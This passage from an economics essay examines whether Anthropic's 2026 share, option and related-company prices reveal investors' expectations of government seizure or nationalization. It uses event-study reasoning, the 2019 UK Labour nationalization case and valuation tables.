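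Most of the gap between those two values comes from counting shares differently. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, which presumably include those that employees and holders of convertible notes can still claim. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96, which implies only about 13 billion. Private funding rounds normally use the fuller count, so the $1.5 trillion is comparable with the $965 billion in May. Comparing the May figure with a value based on the smaller count would leave out more than a quarter of Anthropic's value, and investors might wrongly attribute the difference to the Pentagon.

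The share price then moved sharply in both directions.

| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Closed just over $97 | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| November 24 | Closed at $81.91 after a low of $75.61 | No clear cause |
| November 27 | Up 11%, to about $92 | Nasdaq up 2.3% |
| November 30 | Closed at $106.45, up 15.9% | Rumors of a discovery about encryption |
| December 3 | Closed at about $121 | Record high during the day |
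| December 4 | Down 7% by mid-morning, to about $113 | Reports of weak revenue at OpenAI |

The November 24 prices come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The last two rows come from two Chinese market reports, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) and 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026). At $113, the company was worth about $2 trillion on the fuller share count, or 30 times its third-quarter revenue rate. That multiple had risen from 22 in just over two weeks, without new quarterly results or a change in Anthropic's legal position.

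Market watchers struggled to explain these moves. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause of the November 24 fall was not immediately clear. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quoted an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery," while three brokerages stayed positive about the shares. Six days later the shares were up 30%.

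Interest rates were moving too. On the day of the listing, markets put the chance of a December rate rise by the Federal Reserve at 94%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). For the fast-growing company whose cost of capital exceeds its growth rate by 3 percentage points, a quarter-point rise in that cost lowers the value by about 8%. A half-point rise in the takeover rate, with half of the value recovered, would lower it by the same amount.

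### What an event study could detect

Economists use event studies to separate one piece of news from everything else that moves a share. They take the day of the news and calculate how far the share moved beyond what the market would explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's return. α is the share's usual drift, and β measures how strongly it usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading days, typically a hundred or more. If the abnormal return is much larger than the share's ordinary unexplained moves, they attribute it to the news.

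Anthropic's shares were not yet trading in February or June, and they had traded for only eleven sessions by December 4. On November 27 they gained 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Ignoring drift, the abnormal return was 8.7% if the stock's β against the Nasdaq is 1 and about 4% if it is 3. There is not yet enough data to choose between these values of β.

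The shares' ordinary volatility is the bigger problem. If their unexplained move on a typical day is about 8%, researchers would usually want to see a move of about 16% before they believed it was a real effect. In the three-outcome example, a 5% chance that the state takes the most successful company costs shareholders 26%, so a 16% fall would mean that the chance had risen by about 3 percentage points in a day. If the takeover risk were spread evenly over all outcomes, it would have to rise by 20 points to produce the same fall. A study of Anthropic would therefore miss almost any political news short of a bill passing Congress.

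Researchers normally deal with this problem by averaging over many companies and events. But Anthropic is the only US-listed company whose business is almost entirely AI models, and both of its big confrontations with the government happened before it listed.

An event study also measures only changes in what investors expect. If investors had already marked Anthropic down by 20% over the winter, while its talks with the Pentagon were going badly, and had learned nothing new from the ultimatum, the abnormal return on February 24 would have been zero. Even a fall that day would have combined the effect of takeover fears with that of the sales Anthropic expected to lose, which it put at up to billions of dollars.

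Government news also tends to arrive together with other news, which makes its effect on share prices hard to isolate. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on December 4, the day after senators questioned its chief executive about chips that may have reached China. December 4 also brought a report that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and news of OpenAI's flat revenue, which pulled down AI shares in general. Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices, which faced no hearing, fell about as far.

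### Other places to look

Before the listing, Anthropic's shares traded only in private deals. These deals are infrequent and often need the company's consent, so hardly any might happen during a two-week dispute, and the buyers in those that do are likely to be the most eager ones.

Prediction markets traded on the relevant days, and the odds of a government stake in Anthropic more than doubled between mid-May and the day after the export order. That is good evidence that bettors connected the order with ownership, but the odds don't measure how much they thought shareholders would lose.

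Shares in the listed companies that own part of Anthropic traded daily throughout. Roytburg asked in June whether investors were fully pricing in the government's willingness to switch off Anthropic's main product overnight, and noted that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. But Amazon is so large that its share price is a poor measure of Anthropic's value. If Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic in June, a stake worth about $145 billion, and was itself worth $2.5 trillion, a 26% fall in Anthropic's value from the export order should have lowered Amazon's shares by 1.5%. Ordinary market moves easily hide an effect of that size. Spivak (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Went Fine But Stocks Crashed Anyway. What Gives?*, reported that Amazon fell almost 4% and Alphabet nearly 3% on the day Anthropic listed successfully.

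Amazon's share price was also a poor guide to the effect of the June export order, because Amazon might have gained as a rival part of what it lost as a shareholder. Its own researchers had prompted the order. The order came on a Friday, and by Monday's trading investors had also seen the security executives' letter and Defense Secretary Hegseth's public gloating, so a price change that day can't be attributed to the order alone.

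SoftBank is a more sensitive gauge, because its OpenAI stake is large relative to its size. When the report on OpenAI's revenue came out, SoftBank's shares went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one session in Tokyo, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If Washington threatens a still-private OpenAI the way it threatened Anthropic, SoftBank's share price would probably be the best place to see how investors react.

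Options on Anthropic shares might eventually be more informative than the shares themselves. They began trading on November 23 (Bulusu, 2026, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*), and almost 500,000 contracts had changed hands by noon the next day. That volume doesn't show which way investors leaned, since every contract has a buyer and a seller. The prices are more useful. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so one with a very low strike price pays out only after a large fall. If such puts were expensive, that would suggest investors fear a collapse, which could come from a seizure with little compensation, but also from a copyright judgment or a serious accident.

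If the state paid $4 trillion for Anthropic when the company would otherwise be worth $20 trillion, shareholders would receive about $220 a share on the fuller share count instead of about $1,100. That wouldn't look like a collapse, because $220 is well above any price at which Anthropic has traded. Call options with strikes of $300 or more would be worthless. Investors who expected such a takeover would pay little for those calls, but so would investors who doubted that Anthropic would ever be worth that much. Exchange-traded options also rarely run beyond two or three years, and most versions of this scenario would happen later.

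Whether the shares rise or fall on capability news is another clue. In the example with a $4 trillion barrier and no compensation, good news lowers the share price once the company would otherwise be worth more than $2 trillion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30. According to AiSeek's summary, the New York Post reported that investors expected the company to announce a way to break a powerful form of encryption. Few capabilities seem more likely to interest a government, but buyers apparently treated it as good news.

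This is weak evidence against the idea that investors think Anthropic is close to an uncompensated seizure, because the shares were recovering from a steep fall and the rumor was partly wrong. On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and had told the US government first, but the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Markets were closed that day, so no share price yet reflects the statement.

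### British utilities in 2017 and 2019

Fear of nationalization has clearly affected share prices before. In 2017 Britain's Labour Party, led by Jeremy Corbyn, promised to bring the water companies, the energy networks and Royal Mail into public ownership. It lost that year's election but did much better than most people expected, and the Conservatives lost their majority. Labour repeated the promise for the election of December 12, 2019, and added BT's broadband network. BT's shares fell by up to about 4% in early trading after the announcement.

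Shareholders worried mainly about the price they would get. Labour said Parliament would set it and the state would pay in government bonds. Its plan for the energy networks allowed deductions for pension deficits and for what it called asset stripping since privatization. National Grid and SSE, which own much of the energy network, moved parts of their businesses under holding companies abroad, apparently hoping that investment treaties would protect them. American AI developers with mostly American owners would find it harder to get similar protection.

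The Conservatives won a majority of 80 seats. The next morning, shares of the water and energy companies on Labour's list jumped, mostly by 5% to 10%, while the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, rose about 3.5%.

The jump gives an estimate of what investors had expected to lose. Let W be a company's value without the threat, q the chance of a Labour-led government just before the vote, and L the fraction of the value that shareholders would lose under one. The price before the election was W × (1 − qL). Afterwards it was W, if the threat had gone. If the shares rose by the fraction J, then

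qL = J / (1 + J)

An 8% jump gives a qL of 7.4%, the average loss investors expected before the result was known. Part of the jump came from relief about Brexit and taxes, which lifted the whole market. Subtracting the index's rise leaves a 4.5% jump and a qL of 4.3%.

Dividing by q gives the loss investors expected if Labour governed. Betting markets had put the chance of a Conservative majority at roughly 70% to 75%. A Labour majority looked very unlikely, but Labour might have led a government with the support of smaller parties.

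| Chance of a Labour-led government | Loss implied by the full 8% jump | Loss implied by the 4.5% above the index |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 148% | 86% |
| 15% | 49% | 29% |
| 25% | 30% | 17% |

Shareholders cannot lose 148%, so either investors put the chance of a Labour-led government above 5% or most of the jump had other causes. The losses in the bottom two rows are plausible, but they also reflect the chance that a Labour government would not have carried out the plan. If investors thought it had even odds of doing so, a 17% loss under Labour means a 34% loss in an actual nationalization, or a recovery share of about two thirds. This estimate is useful for an argument about AI because it comes from people with money at stake in a country with reliable courts.

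The estimate is imperfect because Labour might have tightened regulation instead of nationalizing, which would also have hurt shareholders. The jump slightly understates the loss, because Labour could still have won a later election and nationalized.

Investors could attribute the move in water company shares to nationalization risk because the vote settled the question in one night, bettors had put odds on the result, and nothing about the water business changed between Thursday and Friday. A regulator sets water companies' prices, so nobody was hoping for tenfold growth. Investors had much more trouble explaining why utility shares looked cheap in the two years before the vote, because regulators were tightening price limits over the same period, which could also have caused the discount.

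The closest American equivalent was the midterm election of November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded, but Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Is Cratering*, reported three days after the election that its rumored valuation of up to $2 trillion was dropping fast. However, the company had disclosed on November 2 that its growth was slowing and that it had made an operating loss, which would have lowered the rumored valuation regardless of who won.

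### Why one price cannot settle it

The price in the formula from the cost-of-capital view depends on next year's cash, the cost of capital, the growth rate, the takeover rate and the recovery share. Even an investor who knew the price and next year's cash exactly would have one equation with four unknowns. Suppose a company will generate $45 billion in cash next year and the market values it at $1.5 trillion. Each row of the table fits that price.

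| Cost of capital | Growth | Takeover rate | Recovery share | Value if takeover were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | 0% | n/a | $1.5 trillion |
| 12% | 10% | 2% | 50% | $2.25 trillion |
| 11% | 9% | 10% | 90% | $2.25 trillion |
| 12% | 11% | 4% | 50% | $4.5 trillion |

Investors in the first row ignore takeover risk and those in the last row have marked the company down by two thirds, yet both would trade with each other at the same price. The loss is the same in the second and third rows, although the takeover rates differ by a factor of five.

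Outside information narrows the possibilities only slowly. An analyst could estimate the cost of capital from similar listed companies and take the takeover rate from a prediction market, if a good one existed. Growth would still be uncertain, and in this example one percentage point of growth changes the value as much as a 2% takeover rate with half the value recovered. Damodaran's $1.48 trillion valuation of Anthropic is almost the same as the listing price, but even if it leaves takeover out, the match doesn't show that investors applied no discount for the risk. His worst and best cases are very far apart, and a buyer slightly more optimistic than his central case could have discounted the value by a fifth for takeover and still paid $83.

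### Three readings of the prices

Investors may have considered the risk and found it small. A takeover rate of 1% with 80% of the value recovered would lower the price of the fast-growing company by only 6%, too little to see on a price chart. Buyers at the listing had a prospectus that apparently mentioned nationalization, and they paid more than the planned range. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work, but his fund bought shares in May, so he still thought $965 billion was a fair price. He may have thought shareholders would do well out of government intervention, or that the company was worth far more.

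Most investors may also have hardly thought about nationalization. Analysts published very little on it, and the one prediction market on a seizure of Anthropic had about four traders. Private companies' valuations are especially likely to leave out such a risk, because the keenest buyers set the price and pessimists have no practical way to bet against them. Pessimists could do so once options began trading. The shares fell below the offer price on the second day of options trading but had more than recovered within a week, so either there were few such pessimists or they were worried about something else. The British case suggests that investors do price nationalization when a party puts it in a manifesto and an election date is set. American proposals have not reached that point, and a price that ignores them could drop quickly if they did.

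The remaining explanation is that investors do discount for takeover risk, but their hopes for growth hide the discount. In the three-outcome example, a developer with a 10% chance of becoming a $20 trillion company and no takeover risk is worth $1.53 trillion today, very close to the listing price. Suppose the state will take over half of the companies that reach $20 trillion, paying $4 trillion for each. The developer is still worth $1.53 trillion if its chance of the best outcome is 17% instead of 10%. Few investors could tell those two chances apart, and optimists can point to revenue that grew from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to a yearly rate of $68 billion.

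This last reading fits the 2026 evidence best, partly because it is so hard to contradict, but it has limits. If the state were certain to take every $20 trillion company for $4 trillion, the chance of the best outcome would have to be 67% to justify the listing price, which very few investors can believe. Unless investors are wildly optimistic about everything else, the prices are therefore inconsistent with a widespread belief that the state will certainly take the most successful companies on poor terms, though they are consistent with a belief that it will do so half of the time.

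A scheduled vote in Congress could separate the readings, as Britain's election did. Senator Sanders's proposal would take half the stock of each large AI company, so investors know in advance how much they would lose if it became law. If the odds of passage rose by 10 percentage points, the shares should fall by about 5% relative to the market. A smaller fall would suggest that investors had not taken in the news, or that they expected the courts to strike the law down. The bill also covers chip makers, so Nvidia should fall by about as much as Anthropic. If the government instead threatened only companies whose models passed a capability threshold, the leading developer should fall much further than its suppliers.
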